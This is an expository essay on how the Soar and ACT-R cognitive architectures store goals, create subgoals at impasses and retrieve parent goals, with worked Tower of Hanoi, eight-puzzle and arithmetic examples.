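# Goal stacks, impasses and automatic subgoaling in the Soar and ACT-R cognitive architectures

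## Goals, subgoals and stacks in rule-based models of the mind

Soar and ACT-R are cognitive architectures, fixed sets of memories and processes that researchers use to build models of many different tasks. A model of someone driving a car and a model of someone solving a puzzle share the same architecture but differ in their knowledge, which comes from the modeller or from the model's own learning. According to Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest and most widely used architectures of this kind. Researchers still turn to them. For example, *Toward an Integrated Cognitive–Ergonomic Architecture for Human–Machine Interaction* (2026) reviews both as ways of modelling human skill, with welding as the main case.

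Any system that acts over more than one step can't reach most goals directly, so it has to work on a subgoal for a while and then return to the original goal. Its designer therefore has to decide how the system stores its current goal, what creates a subgoal, and what happens when its knowledge isn't enough to choose the next step. Soar and ACT-R handle these questions differently, and ACT-R's developers changed their approach over time. People who build agents from language models now face a similar design problem, and many of them would also like to have a record that shows an agent's goals.

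### Rules, working memory and operators

In 1972, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, used the example of a parent who has to get a child to nursery school, which Anderson (1993) repeats in *Problem Solving and Learning*. In a rule-based model, working memory holds the currently active information: the child is at home, the child should be at school, there is a car outside, and it is raining. The know-how is in production rules, which are if-then rules that test working memory and change it when they match. One such rule might be: if the goal is to have someone at a place too far away to walk to, and a car is available, then propose driving there. When the rule fires, it changes working memory, which lets other rules match. This succession of firings produces behaviour without a master program that lists the steps in order.

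Driving, in this example, is an operator, a mental or physical action that turns one state of the problem into another. Anderson characterises an operator by what must be true before it can apply and by what it changes. Driving needs a working car, and it changes where the child is. The possible states and the operators that connect them make up a problem space. Solving a problem means searching that space for a sequence of operators that leads from the present state to one that satisfies the goal. The solver generates states as it goes, by acting or by imagining the action, and doesn't need to represent the whole space in advance.

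The two architectures encode this know-how differently. In ACT-R, a single rule holds both the condition and the action, and one rule fires at a time. Soar uses separate rules to propose, evaluate and apply an operator. For the school run, one rule might propose driving and another walking, an evaluation rule might prefer driving when it rains, and application rules would start the drive only after the architecture had selected driving. Soar's treatment of subgoals depends on the fact that knowledge can run out at any of these steps.

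The architectures also differ in working memory. ACT-R limits it to a fixed set of buffers, each holding one chunk (a unit of declarative memory, such as a single fact), while Soar puts no limit on its size. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, considers this perhaps the most fundamental difference between the two, because an ACT-R model must keep moving intermediate results into long-term memory and retrieving them, while a Soar model can keep them in working memory. These intermediate results include suspended goals.

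### From the General Problem Solver to Soar and ACT-R

Now suppose the car in Newell and Simon's example won't start. The difference between the parent's present situation and the desired one is distance, and a car reduces distance. The car needs a new battery, which a repair shop can supply, but the staff there don't know that the parent needs one, so the parent phones them. The call makes sense only as the last in a series of subgoals that serve the original goal of delivering the child.

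Newell and Simon called this method means-ends analysis. The solver compares the current state with the goal, picks out the most important difference, and looks for an operator that reduces it. If the operator can be applied, the solver applies it and compares again. If something blocks the operator, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal, which the solver treats in the same way, to whatever depth the problem requires. Anderson thought the method so basic that he suspected it was innate in humans and other primates, though he also said that not all human problem solving follows it.

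The General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw developed in 1957, was the first program to make the method work. It grew out of their earlier program for proving theorems in logic. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) documents a version with three types of goal: transform one object into another, reduce a difference between two objects, and apply an operator to an object. One of its test problems was to turn the formula "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". Given a transform goal, the program matched the two formulas and selected a difference between them, such as R being on the left in one and on the right in the other. It then set a reduce goal and searched for an operator relevant to that difference. To try the operator, it set an apply goal, and if the formula did not yet have the form the operator required,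 it set further subgoals.

GPS worked on one goal at a time. Its goals formed a hierarchical network, and after each piece of work the program moved down to a new subgoal or back up to the goal above. Newell and his colleagues also kept the code that handled goals separate from knowledge about particular kinds of problems. One package supplied the facts about logic, and another supplied those for the missionaries-and-cannibals river-crossing puzzle. This division between a fixed core and exchangeable knowledge is close to the idea of a cognitive architecture.

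Soar descends directly from GPS. Newell built it with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and versions of it have run since mid-1982. In *SOAR*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987) trace its ancestry through GPS to the logic program of 1956. They wanted a system capable of general intelligence that could work on the full range of tasks, use whatever method a task required, and learn from everything it did. They ran it on puzzles, small routine jobs and part of an industrial program that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. They also intended Soar as the basis of a psychological theory, but said that the theory was not yet well developed.

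John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed ACT-R from the study of memory. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, trace it from a 1973 model of human associative memory through the ACT theory of 1976 and ACT* of 1983 to ACT-R in 1993. Its purpose is to predict and explain what people do, including how long they take. One model that Ritter and colleagues describe drives a simulated car; with added knowledge of how to dial a telephone, it predicts how much dialling disturbs the driving. Researchers have since also put ACT-R into real-world agents and used Soar to model human behaviour, as Laird notes in comparing the two architectures.

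Both projects kept subgoals but changed how a system gets them. One of Anderson's sample rules for ACT*, taken from geometry, says that if the goal is to prove two triangles congruent, then try to prove that their corresponding parts are congruent. The subgoal is part of the rule, so either someone had to write the rule or the model had to learn it. In the 1987 version of Soar, only the architecture creates goals. It does so whenever the available knowledge fails to settle a decision, which Soar's designers call an impasse.

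### A goal stack and the Tower of Hanoi

For a long time the usual way to hold such a chain of subgoals was a stack, a last-in, first-out store. To push an item is to put it on top, and to pop one is to take the top item off. In an architecture with a goal stack, the newest goal controls behaviour. If the system can't achieve that goal directly, it pushes a subgoal on top of it. When it has achieved the subgoal, it pops it and returns to the parent goal. The stack holds only the chain from the current subgoal back to the original goal, so it keeps no record of finished subgoals, whereas GPS recorded its attempts in the goal network.

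The Tower of Hanoi is psychologists' favourite exercise for goal stacks. It has three pegs, A, B and C, and a set of disks of different sizes. The solver may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) work through a version with four disks, numbered from 1 (the smallest) to 4, which all start on peg A. They write a goal as a disk and a destination, so 4:C means "get disk 4 to peg C".

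The solver can't carry out 4:C at once, because three smaller disks lie on top of disk 4. It can find the right move with the goal-recursion algorithm, a procedure that Altmann and Trafton credit to Simon. The algorithm starts with the largest disk that is out of place and works out where each smaller disk has to go to stop blocking the one before. One disk blocks another if it is smaller and sits on the peg the other must leave or the peg it must reach. Disk 3 therefore has to go to the only peg that disk 4 is neither leaving nor moving to, which gives 3:B. Disk 2 lies on disk 3, so the same reasoning gives 2:C. Disk 1 lies on disk 2, which gives 1:B. Nothing blocks 1:B, so the solver makes that move.

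The table shows the stack through the first four moves. The newest goal is on the right, and the disks on each peg are listed from bottom to top.

| Move | Goals pushed before the move | Stack after the move | Pegs after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:B | 4:C, 3:B, 2:C, 1:B | 4:C, 3:B, 2:C | A: 4, 3, 2; B: 1; C: empty |
| 2:C | none | 4:C, 3:B | A: 4, 3; B: 1; C: 2 |
| 1:C | 1:C | 4:C, 3:B | A: 4, 3; B: empty; C: 2, 1 |
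| 3:B | none | 4:C | A: 4; B: 3; C: 2, 1 |

The second move requires no planning. Once the solver pops 1:B, 2:C is on top of the stack and disk 2 can move. Then 3:B comes to the top, but disk 1 is now on peg B, so the solver has to push a new subgoal, 1:C, to move it out of the way. After the fourth move, only 4:C remains. Disks 1 and 2 are in the way on C, and the solver needs another round of subgoals (2:B, then 1:A) before disk 4 reaches its peg on the eighth move. At every point, the stack has the right goal on top. People who think aloud while solving the puzzle can sound much like this. Anderson quotes one who says that disk 4 has to go to a certain peg, that disk 3 is in the way, and that disk 1 is in the way of disk 3.

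### Where goals come from, where they stay and what they explain

We need to separate several easily confused questions before we can conclude from the table that a system which solves the puzzle must contain something like the third column.

Rule-based models can differ in where their subgoals come from. A modeller could write the goal-recursion algorithm into production rules, so that a rule pushes 3:B whenever disk 3 blocks disk 4. Or the architecture could open a subgoal itself when the system selects the move 4:C but cannot carry it out. The moves might be identical, but the modeller would have to foresee more in the first case, because rules that push subgoals cover only the difficulties that somebody wrote them for or that the model has already learned to handle.

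A system can recover its earlier goals in several ways. After the first move, the solver needs 2:C, which a stack always returns. The solver could instead have stored 2:C as an ordinary memory, which it might fail to retrieve, or stored nothing and worked out 2:C again by looking at the board and going through disks 4, 3 and 2. Altmann and Trafton argue that early theorists confused the order of a system's steps with the kind of memory that supports that order. Means-ends analysis requires the system to return to the parent goal, but it doesn't require a stack. A person would have to remember 3:B through five to ten seconds of other mental work before needing it.

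Finally, whether a record of goals explains what the system does is a separate question from how the goals are stored. A goal structure is the set of current and suspended goals, together with links showing which goals serve which others. It is legible if someone who did not build the system can read it. A goal record is faithful if the recorded goals are the ones that cause the behaviour.

The puzzle shows that a record can be readable without being faithful to the process that chose the moves. Suppose two programs both print the table above as they run. The stack program chooses each move from the top of its stack. The shortcut program chooses moves without using goals. On odd-numbered moves it shifts disk 1 one peg along, from A to B to C and back to A, and on even-numbered moves it makes the only legal move that leaves disk 1 alone. This produces 1:B, 2:C, 1:C and 3:B, and it brings disk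 4 to peg C on the eighth move, as the stack program does. A separate routine works out what a stack would have contained and prints that. The two printouts are identical, but the shortcut program's printout doesn't show how it chose its moves.

We can tell the two programs apart by changing the goal record during a run, but not by reading more of the printout. Suppose we stop both programs after the second move, when 3:B is the newest goal, and change that entry to 3:C. The stack program must now move disk 2 off peg C, so its third move puts disk 1 on peg A, out of the way. The shortcut program still moves disk 1 to peg C.

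A record of goals can differ from the cause of behaviour in subtler ways than a decorative printout does. After making the move 1:B, Altmann and Trafton's solver may retrieve the stored goal 2:C or plan the move afresh from disk 4 downwards. A stack would list 2:C as the pending goal in both cases, even though the solver did not use the stored entry in the second. An accurate record may also omit part of the cause. Laird explains that both architectures attach numbers to their memories and rules, including activation, which affects how likely the system is to retrieve a memory and how fast it does so. These numbers influence retrieval and choice, but they never appear in working memory and no rule can test them. A printout of working memory alone would therefore show which goal was selected without showing how these numbers affected the selection.

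A record of goals can also be hard to read even when the program runs on it. In GPS-2-2, the goal in the current-goal cell set the context for everything the program did next. But each goal took up about 100 to 150 words of computer memory, with its attributes filed under codes such as G1 and G25, and Newell wrote the guide to them for readers who already knew the programming language and the published accounts of the program.

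## Soar: subgoals arise when a decision fails

When Soar reaches an impasse, the architecture itself creates a subgoal to resolve it. Newell and colleagues called this automatic subgoaling and considered it the most novel feature of their design. They argued that difficulties ultimately come from a lack of knowledge about what to do next. If a fixed part of the system can detect that lack, it can also set the goal of overcoming it.

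Automatic subgoaling differs from universal subgoaling, which means that any decision Soar can't make can become the subject of a subgoal. An architecture could have one without the other. For example, it could create subgoals automatically for actions that it can't carry out, but choose at random between actions that it can't rank. Soar can create subgoals in both cases, so deciding which tile to move in a puzzle can become a task with its own operators and subgoals.

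All of this depends on what it means for knowledge to run out, which Soar's decision procedure defines fairly exactly.

### How Soar reaches a decision

Soar repeats the same cycle for as long as it runs. Laird illustrates the steps with a robot that has to pick up an object:

1. Input: data from the sensors enter working memory, along with anything that Soar has retrieved from its long-term memories. The robot now has a figure for its distance from the object.
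2. Elaboration: rules add conclusions that follow from what is already there. One rule might mark the object as close enough to pick up if it is no more than eight inches away, so that other rules can test for the mark instead of the distance.
3. Proposal: rules propose operators that suit the situation. If the robot can see the object, faces it, is still too far away and has a clear path, a rule proposes moving forward.
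4. Evaluation: rules compare the proposed operators and record the outcome as preferences.
5. Selection: a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select one operator.
6. Application: rules that match the selected operator carry it out. Here, a rule puts a command to move forward in the motor buffer.
7. Output: Soar sends the command to the motors and returns to the input step.

Laird groups elaboration, proposal and evaluation into one phase because their rules fire in parallel, as soon as they match. The rules tend to fire in waves, since a rule can't evaluate an operator until another rule has proposed it. The phase ends at quiescence, when no more rules fire and no earlier conclusions need withdrawing. By then, every rule that bears on the decision has contributed, so if Soar still can't choose an operator, it has to find the missing knowledge in some other way.

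Anything these rules create lasts only as long as the rules' conditions hold. If someone steps between the robot and the object, the rule that proposed moving forward stops matching and the proposal disappears. Changes made by applying an operator remain, because applying it often makes its own conditions false. For example, a robot can put one block on another only if the second block is clear, which it no longer is after the move.

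### How preferences settle a choice

An operator becomes a candidate when a rule gives it an acceptable preference. Other preferences reject a candidate, rank it above or below another (better, worse), rate it on its own (best, worst), or mark it as indifferent, meaning it doesn't matter whether Soar picks it or another candidate. Versions since 1987 have added preferences that require or prohibit an operator, and numerical preferences that Soar can adjust by learning from rewards.

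The Soar manual describes the decision procedure as a series of tests and filters. If rules require exactly one operator and don't prohibit it, Soar selects it immediately. Otherwise, the procedure collects the acceptable candidates and removes those that rules prohibit or reject, then any that are worse than another candidate. If some of the remaining candidates are best, it keeps only those, then removes the worst. Whenever a filter leaves a single candidate, Soar selects it. If several remain and all are indifferent, Soar chooses among them at random or weights the choice by their numerical preferences.

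Suppose rules propose driving, cycling and walking to the nursery school. One rule rejects cycling because the child has no helmet. Another marks walking as best, and a third makes driving better than walking when it rains. On a dry day the procedure removes cycling and then selects walking, the only best candidate. On a wet day it removes walking before it considers which candidates are best, so it selects driving even though walking is marked as best. According to the manual, this order lets knowledge about how two operators compare override a judgement about only one of them.

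Without the rules that favour walking or driving, both would get through all the filters. Soar would then pick one only if a rule had marked them as indifferent. Newell and colleagues wanted every preference to rest on positive knowledge, including the judgement that a choice doesn't matter. In Soar's sense, knowledge has run out when every matching rule has fired and the preferences still don't single out one operator or a set of interchangeable ones. It has also run out when Soar has selected an operator but the rules don't complete it.

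### Types of impasse

In 1987, Soar's decision procedure filled slots for a problem space, a state and an operator at each level of the goal stack, and a failure to fill any of them could cause an impasse. Only the architecture set goals, so no preference could select one. The current procedure selects only operators, so there are fewer types of impasse.

| What goes wrong | 1987 name | Current name |
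|---|---|---|
| Rules propose no candidate | No-change | State no-change |
| Rules reject every candidate | Rejection | State no-change |
| Preferences don't separate the remaining candidates | Tie | Operator tie |
| Preferences contradict each other (A is better than B, and B is better than A) | Conflict | Operator conflict |
| The selected operator is still in place at the next decision | No-change | Operator no-change |
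| Rules require two operators, or require and prohibit the same one | None | Constraint failure |

Laird counts three types of impasse, one for each kind of missing knowledge, because he treats tie and conflict as one type and leaves out constraint failure. In a state no-change, Soar lacks knowledge of what it could do and usually needs new proposals. In a tie or conflict, it lacks knowledge of which proposal to choose and needs further preferences. In an operator no-change, it usually lacks knowledge of how to carry out its choice. The manual also includes constraint failure, which doesn't fit this scheme. It occurs when rules create incompatible preferences that no additional preference can reconcile, so Soar can resolve it only if some of the conflicting preferences are removed.

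### What a substate contains and how it ends

When Soar reaches an impasse, it adds a substate to working memory and links it to the state in which the decision failed, known as the superstate. Older papers call the substate a subgoal. Laird prefers "substate" because the structure holds more than information about a goal.

Soar puts very little into a new subgoal. In a 1987 example from the eight puzzle, where three moves had tied, the subgoal contained a link to the goal above, the type of impasse, a note that there were several choices, the slot that Soar had failed to fill, and the three moves. Its problem space, state and operator were all undecided. Rules had to supply everything else, including what would count as an answer and how to look for one.

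Soar runs the same decision cycle in a substate as it does elsewhere. The substate has its own preferences, and if a decision fails there, Soar adds another substate below it. Rules in a substate can read every state above it and retrieve facts and past experiences from long-term memory. But only the top state has buffers for perception and movement, so that reasoning there can monitor all contact with the outside world.

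In the goal stack for the Tower of Hanoi, only the newest goal controlled behaviour, but in Soar the older levels remain active too. In each phase, Soar processes states from oldest to newest, and a rule can fire at any level where it matches. Most of the work still takes place at the newest level because, as Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1991) explain in *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture*, all the other levels have reached impasses.

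When a rule in a substate creates something and attaches it to a higher state, Soar treats it as a result and keeps it, without needing a special instruction to return it. A typical result is a preference that breaks a tie. How long a result lasts depends on its role in the higher state. A preference lasts only while the facts it was based on still hold, but a motor command issued as part of an operator stays in place. Soar can also turn the reasoning behind a result into a learned rule, which prevents the same impasse next time.

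A substate ends as soon as a decision becomes possible in a state above it, whether because of the substate's own work or because of outside events. Laird describes a robot that is building a tower and has stopped to choose between several blocks. If a person takes away all the blocks but one, only one proposal remains, so Soar selects it and removes the substate with everything in it that isn't a result. Likewise, if Soar is comparing two operators and finds a reason to reject the first, it immediately selects the second without evaluating it.

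Newell and colleagues pointed out that the architecture defines when a subgoal ends but not what counts as its success or failure. The disappearance of a level from the stack therefore doesn't show whether Soar solved the problem, abandoned it or no longer needed to solve it.

### Choosing a move in the eight puzzle

The eight puzzle has eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three frame with one empty cell, and each move slides a neighbouring tile into that cell. Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, trace Soar's decisions on this problem:

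| Row | Start | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Middle | empty, 8, 4 | 8, empty, 4 |
| Bottom | 7, 6, 5 | same as at the start |

Soar was given a plan for the whole puzzle, to get the empty cell into its final position, then the empty cell and tile 1, then those two and tile 2, and so on. Each stage was an operator, beginning with place-blank.

Soar selected place-blank, but no rule could carry it out directly. This caused an operator no-change impasse, so Soar created a substate in which it could look for a sequence of ordinary moves. It could legally slide tile 8 left, tile 7 up or tile 2 down. No rule favoured any of these moves, so they tied, and Soar created a second substate to choose among them.

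The operators in this second substate evaluated moves. There was one for each of the tied moves, and these operators could have tied in their turn, with no end to the process. A set of standard rules prevented this by marking the evaluation operators as indifferent. Soar selected the one for moving left, but again no rule could carry it out, because no rule computed how good that move was. This second no-change impasse led to a third substate, where Soar tried the move out internally. At that point the stack looked like this, with the newest level at the bottom:

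| Level | Why the level exists | Operator at this level |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Soar has the task of solving the puzzle | place-blank |
| G2 | Operator no-change: no rule carries out place-blank | None: left, up and down tie |
| G3 | Operator tie: no rule ranks left, up and down | Evaluate left |
| G4 | Operator no-change: no rule computes a value for left | Left, as a trial |

Sliding tile 8 to the left puts the empty cell in the centre, as place-blank requires, so the trial succeeded. Soar gave G2 a preference for that move, which allowed a decision there and removed G3 and G4 together. It then made the move in G2 itself, which completed place-blank and removed G2 as well. Soar went on to place tile 1.

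If the trial had led to some other board, Soar would have had to choose a move from there, and the next tie would have added two more levels to the stack. Repeating this produces a depth-first search, in which the program follows one line of moves as far as it can before trying another. With different knowledge, the same impasses lead to a different kind of search. On a board with the rows 2 8 3, 1 6 4 and 7 _ 5, Newell and colleagues had Soar score each move by whether it put a tile into its final cell (1), took one out (−1) or did neither (0). Sliding tile 6 down scored 1 and the other two moves scored −1, so Soar slid it down. Choosing each move this way produces steepest-ascent hill climbing, which always takes the step with the highest immediate score, even though nobody had programmed hill climbing as a procedure.

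They also ran that board with an extra rule that gave a best preference to any move that put a tile into its final cell. Soar again slid tile 6 down, but without a subgoal. On the next board the rule applied to none of the legal moves, and Soar reached a tie. Whether a subgoal arises therefore depends on the system's knowledge at that moment as well as on the task. Two Soar programs could make identical moves but have different subgoals on their stacks.

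The architecture creates the substate, but the idea of evaluating each option by trying it out comes from rules. Rosenbloom and colleagues counted 55 default rules for responding to impasses, 33 of which set up this kind of lookahead after a tie. Without default rules or knowledge of the task, Soar can fall into an endless series of impasses, each about how to deal with the last. Rosenbloom and colleagues thought some of this knowledge must be innate, though they didn't know how much. The current Soar tutorial still teaches programmers to break ties by trying operators on internal copies of the state.

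### How tasks break down into smaller ones

Soar uses the operator no-change impasse to divide large tasks into smaller ones. In one of Laird's examples, a robot selects the operator move-block. No rule carries out the whole action, so Soar creates a substate. In the substate, rules propose pick-up and, later, put-down. These are also too complex for one step, so each leads to a further substate with operators such as move-above, move-down and close-gripper, which control the arm directly.

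The programmer still has to provide the knowledge that picking up a block is part of moving it. In ACT*, a rule could set pick-up as a subgoal of move-block. In Soar, a rule proposes pick-up when move-block has been selected one level up and Soar can't apply it. Rosenbloom and colleagues acknowledge that a Soar operator and the subgoal for carrying it out together correspond to the deliberately created subgoals of other AI systems. The operator specifies the task, and the impasse turns it into something that needs further problem solving.

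Soar's version is more flexible because no stored plan fixes how a task is divided into subtasks. If the robot gains rules that carry out pick-up directly, the substate for pick-up no longer arises. Without those rules, it can use the substate to plan, search its memory for a similar case, or look around. Laird gives this as the main difference between Soar and planning systems with a fixed hierarchy of tasks.

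Rosenbloom and colleagues built two subtraction programs that show how much of a goal hierarchy a programmer can leave out. They based the first on a detailed hierarchy, in which borrowing was a subgoal of subtracting a column, and borrowing from the left and borrowing into the right were subgoals of borrowing. The second had no hierarchy, only nine simple operators, such as writing down a difference or moving one column to the left, and Soar could consider any of them at any time.

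Once the second program had learned which operators to prefer, it was given 22 − 3. It selected the operator for writing a difference in the right-hand column, but this operator works only if the top digit is at least as large as the bottom one. Because 2 is smaller than 3, Soar reached an impasse and followed a default strategy of looking for a situation in which the blocked operator would work. It had to turn the 2 into 12, which first required borrowing from the column on the left. It then wrote 9, moved left and wrote 1. The subgoals that arose resembled the hierarchy in the first program.

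The default strategy here is the one GPS used when an operator didn't fit the current situation. The subtraction example supports the claim that programmers didn't need to write subgoals in advance. They still had to write the conditions under which each operator works, and those conditions, together with what Soar had learned about when to use each operator, determined which subgoals appeared.

### The agent's goals are ordinary data

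A substate in Soar's stack records which decision failed. Soar has no predefined structure for the goals an agent is trying to achieve, so these appear in working memory as ordinary content, if they appear at all.

The manual's example program has to stack three blocks into a tower, with A on B and B on C. One rule checks whether the blocks are in this arrangement and stops the program when they are. During a run, working memory contains the positions of the blocks and the possible moves, but no description of the tower to be built. A programmer could instead store that description in working memory and write a general rule that compares it with the blocks. Both are normal ways to write a Soar program, and the manual adds that some goals are hard to represent explicitly.

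In 1987, each level of Soar's stack still had a slot called "goal", but the architecture put little in it beyond a symbol and the details of the impasse. In the eight puzzle, a rule added the description of the target board.

The details of an impasse are therefore more reliable than a description of a task goal as an explanation of behaviour. The architecture writes the impasse details, and rules can't alter them. Laird, comparing Soar with ACT-R, classes them as status data, which give the agent read-only information about its own processing. If a substate records a tie between three moves, Soar did fail to choose between them, and that failure caused the substate. A description of a task goal explains behaviour only if the rules use it. A programmer could put a description of the finished tower into working memory without writing a rule that tests it, and the blocks would move exactly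 as before.

Legibility also depends on the names the programmer chooses. Level G2 in the eight-puzzle stack makes sense to a reader because the programmer named its operator place-blank. Soar would run the same way with any other names for objects and operators, as long as the programmer used them consistently.

### Why make every decision open to subgoals?

Soar uses universal subgoaling because it is supposed to handle a wide range of tasks, and a designer can't predict which decisions will be difficult. The system might have trouble deciding which move to make, how to carry it out or how good its outcome would be, and any of these decisions might take calculation, search, memory or advice. Newell and colleagues concluded that a generally intelligent system should be able to use its full problem-solving ability on each of them. If it relied on a fixed procedure to evaluate moves, for example,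 its evaluations could be no better than that procedure allowed.

They also argued that the architecture should detect the difficulties. Its decision procedure succeeds only when the available knowledge is adequate, so a failure shows that more is needed. Four types of impasse were enough to produce all the types of subgoal they wanted. Because the architecture creates every subgoal, it can also detect when one has become unnecessary, and it can check the whole stack at every decision with little computation. Other AI systems of the time rarely did this because it took too much computation. Laird notes that some present-day architectures have a separate module for reasoning about their own reasoning, whereas Soar does this in substates, using the same operators and rules as for everything else.

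The argument works for missing and contradictory knowledge, but it doesn't cover mistaken knowledge. If a rule clearly favours the wrong operator, Soar has enough knowledge to decide, so it selects that operator without an impasse or a subgoal. The rule that favours moving tiles into their final cells has this weakness. It let Soar avoid a subgoal on one board, but Newell and colleagues warned that it would sometimes choose a wrong move, since a solver often has to move a tile out of place temporarily. When that happens, Soar has to discover the error later and recover from it.

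An impasse does not always reflect a lack of knowledge. Suppose a robot knows how to drive across a room, selects an operator for doing so, and sends the right command to its motors. Driving takes several seconds, which is many decision cycles, so the same operator is still selected at the next decision. Soar treats this as an operator no-change impasse and creates a substate, just as it would if the robot did not know how to drive.

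This problem hardly arose in the first versions of Soar. In 1987, interaction with an external environment was still listed as a missing feature. Newell and colleagues gave three explanations that year for an operator no-change: the operator was too complex for rules to carry out directly, it was incompletely specified, or it didn't apply to the current state. Waiting became a possible cause only after the developers connected Soar to sensors and motors, an addition that Rosenbloom and colleagues described in 1991 as one of the most recent.

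Laird replies that the impasse means only that Soar lacks the knowledge to complete the operator immediately, either because no rules exist for it or because the action takes time. Usually the agent just waits in the substate, which disappears once the action is complete and a new decision is possible. The agent can still react to changes while it waits, because the levels above remain active. This is a good defence of the mechanism, since waiting in a substate does no harm. But it relies on a weaker claim than Newell and colleagues' original claim that goals arise from not knowing what to do next. An operator no-change on the stack can mean that the agent is stuck, that it is working through the parts of a larger task, or that it is waiting for its wheels to finish turning. An observer has to look at the rest of working memory to find out which.

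## ACT-R: from a goal stack to goals held as ordinary memories

In every version of ACT-R, production rules create subgoals, so a subgoal describes a task rather than a failed decision. The versions differ in how they store the parent goal while the model works on the subgoal. Those of the 1990s kept parent goals on a stack, which never lost them. Later versions keep only the current goal immediately available, so the model has to retrieve the parent from memory, and the retrieval can fail.

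### Goals with a special status

In Anderson's 1983 ACT* theory, goals stayed active without rehearsal, unlike other items in working memory. Goals were also linked to related goals. According to Altmann and Trafton, this made the return to a parent goal reliable, because the subgoal pointed to it.

The 1993 and 1998 versions of ACT-R kept goals on a stack, and production rules pushed and popped them. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) shows how this works when a model adds numbers column by column. In plain words, two of its rules are:

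- Push rule: if the goal is to go through the columns, and there is another column to the left of the last one finished, then push the subgoal of adding that column.
- Pop rule: if the goal is to go through the columns, and there is no column to the left of the last one finished, then pop this goal.

Suppose the model has to add 47 and 36. An earlier rule has pushed the goal "go through the columns", and the push rule now puts "add the ones column" on top of it. Rules for that subgoal retrieve the fact that 7 + 6 = 13, write 3 and carry 1. One of them then pops the subgoal, which brings "go through the columns" back to the top. The push rule fires again for the tens column. Once that column is done, no columns are left, so the pop rule fires and the model returns to its original goal of adding the two numbers.

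If we deleted the push rule, the model would get stuck at "go through the columns", because none of its other rules would match. In the same situation, Soar would reach an impasse and create a substate, without needing a rule to call for a subgoal. ACT-R still has no equivalent. Laird notes that it has no buffer that shows whether it has found a rule to fire, so no rule can respond to a failure to find one.

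ACT-R's stack also needed a rule to remove a subgoal. If someone wrote down the answer while the model was adding the ones column, the subgoal would stay on the stack until a rule popped it. In the same situation, Soar could drop the substate without such a rule.

ACT-R's stack is easier to read than Soar's. A reader can see what the model is trying to do from a goal like "add the tens column", but not from Soar's "operator no-change". The top entry also reflects what is driving the model's behaviour, because rules test it before they fire. The entries below it don't affect behaviour until the ones above them are popped.

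### The case for a stack, and its developers' doubts

In *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, Anderson, Bothell and colleagues (2004) argue that people need to keep a goal in mind when their surroundings don't supply one. Their example is a person who sees the numbers 64 and 36 and could add them, subtract them or dial them on a phone. In *ACT*, Anderson (1996) argues that subgoals give behaviour an abstract, hierarchical structure, which he considers an important part of what sets human cognition apart from that of other species. A stack guarantees that the solver can return through every level of subgoals.

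The stack also let modellers simulate complex problem solving before they had a full theory of how people remember goals. Altmann and Trafton regard this as the stack's real contribution. A stack-based model of the Tower of Hanoi closely matched how long people took over each move.

But even ACT-R's developers, Anderson and Christian Lebiere, admitted in their 1998 book on it to "not being particularly sanguine" about a stack that keeps every goal perfectly in order. They thought the assumption had attracted little attention because most tasks have shallow goal structures, and they expected that research on the Tower of Hanoi might expose problems with it.

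Altmann and Trafton set out these problems in a 1999 paper with the example of a trip to a conference. The traveller plans backwards from getting to the conference, to taking a plane, to getting a shuttle to the airport, and then acts in the opposite order. A stack produces exactly this reversal. But as a theory of memory, it implies that people never forget a pending goal, always return to the most recent one first, and remember goals without effort. Altmann and Trafton argued that human behaviour contradicts all three implications.

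They also thought that a modelling convenience had turned into a psychological claim. For example, one group of psychologists asked why people remember an action better if they intend to perform it. The group ruled out rehearsal partly because goals in ACT* didn't need it.

### The goal-activation model

Altmann and Trafton's goal-activation model, published in full in 2002, uses ACT-R with the goal stack switched off. It stores goals in declarative memory along with other facts. To select a goal, the model samples memory and retrieves whichever goal is most active at that moment, so a goal can direct behaviour only while it is more active than its competitors.

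They calculate a goal's activation, m, as follows:

m = ln(n/√T)

Here n is the number of times the model has sampled the goal, and T is the goal's age. A goal becomes more active each time the model samples it and less active between samples.

The formula simplifies ACT-R's general equation for the effect of past use on a memory, B = ln(Σ tⱼ^−d), where tⱼ is the time since the memory's jth use and d is a decay rate, usually 0.5. Each use raises activation, but its contribution shrinks over time. If the uses are evenly spaced over the goal's lifetime, the sum is about 2n/√T. Altmann and Trafton leave out the 2 because it raises every goal's activation equally.

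Suppose the model forms a new goal and does nothing but sample it every tenth of a second for two seconds. At that point, n is 20 and T is 2, so the goal's activation is ln(20/√2), or about 2.65. The model then turns to other work. When the goal is 10 seconds old, n is still 20, and its activation has fallen to ln(20/√10), or about 1.84.

The actual decline in ACT-R would be steeper, because the simplified formula assumes evenly spaced samples, and here they all come at the start of the goal's lifetime. The general equation gives a fall of about 1.3 over those eight seconds, compared with 0.8 from the simplified formula.

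#### Interference from old goals

Whether 2.65 is enough depends on the other goals in memory. The model doesn't delete goals it has achieved, so they stay in memory and fade gradually. Altmann and Trafton define the interference level as the average activation of the most active goal other than the one the model needs. The needed goal is the one the model is most likely to retrieve only if its activation is above this level. The outcome is uncertain either way, because ACT-R adds random noise to every activation on each cycle.

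To estimate the interference level, they assume an endless series of earlier goals, formed at regular intervals and all strengthened by the same amount. This gives:

interference level = ln(n) − ½ ln(t) − s ln(1/(2s) − 1)

Here t is the interval between new goals and s is the amount of noise. For the Tower of Hanoi, t is 7 seconds and s is 0.3. If every goal gets 20 samples, the interference level is about 2.14. The new goal starts above this level, at 2.65, but sinks below it after about five and a half seconds. At 10 seconds, when its activation is 1.84, an old goal is more likely to come to mind.

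Altmann and Trafton consider this decline useful. If the current goal stayed at full strength, the model would tend to keep pursuing it after it stopped being relevant. Because the goal fades, the model periodically has to check what it should be doing.

#### The time it takes to set a goal

A new goal has to become more active than the old ones, which takes time because the model can take only one sample at a time. By contrast, a goal pushed onto a stack is fully available immediately.

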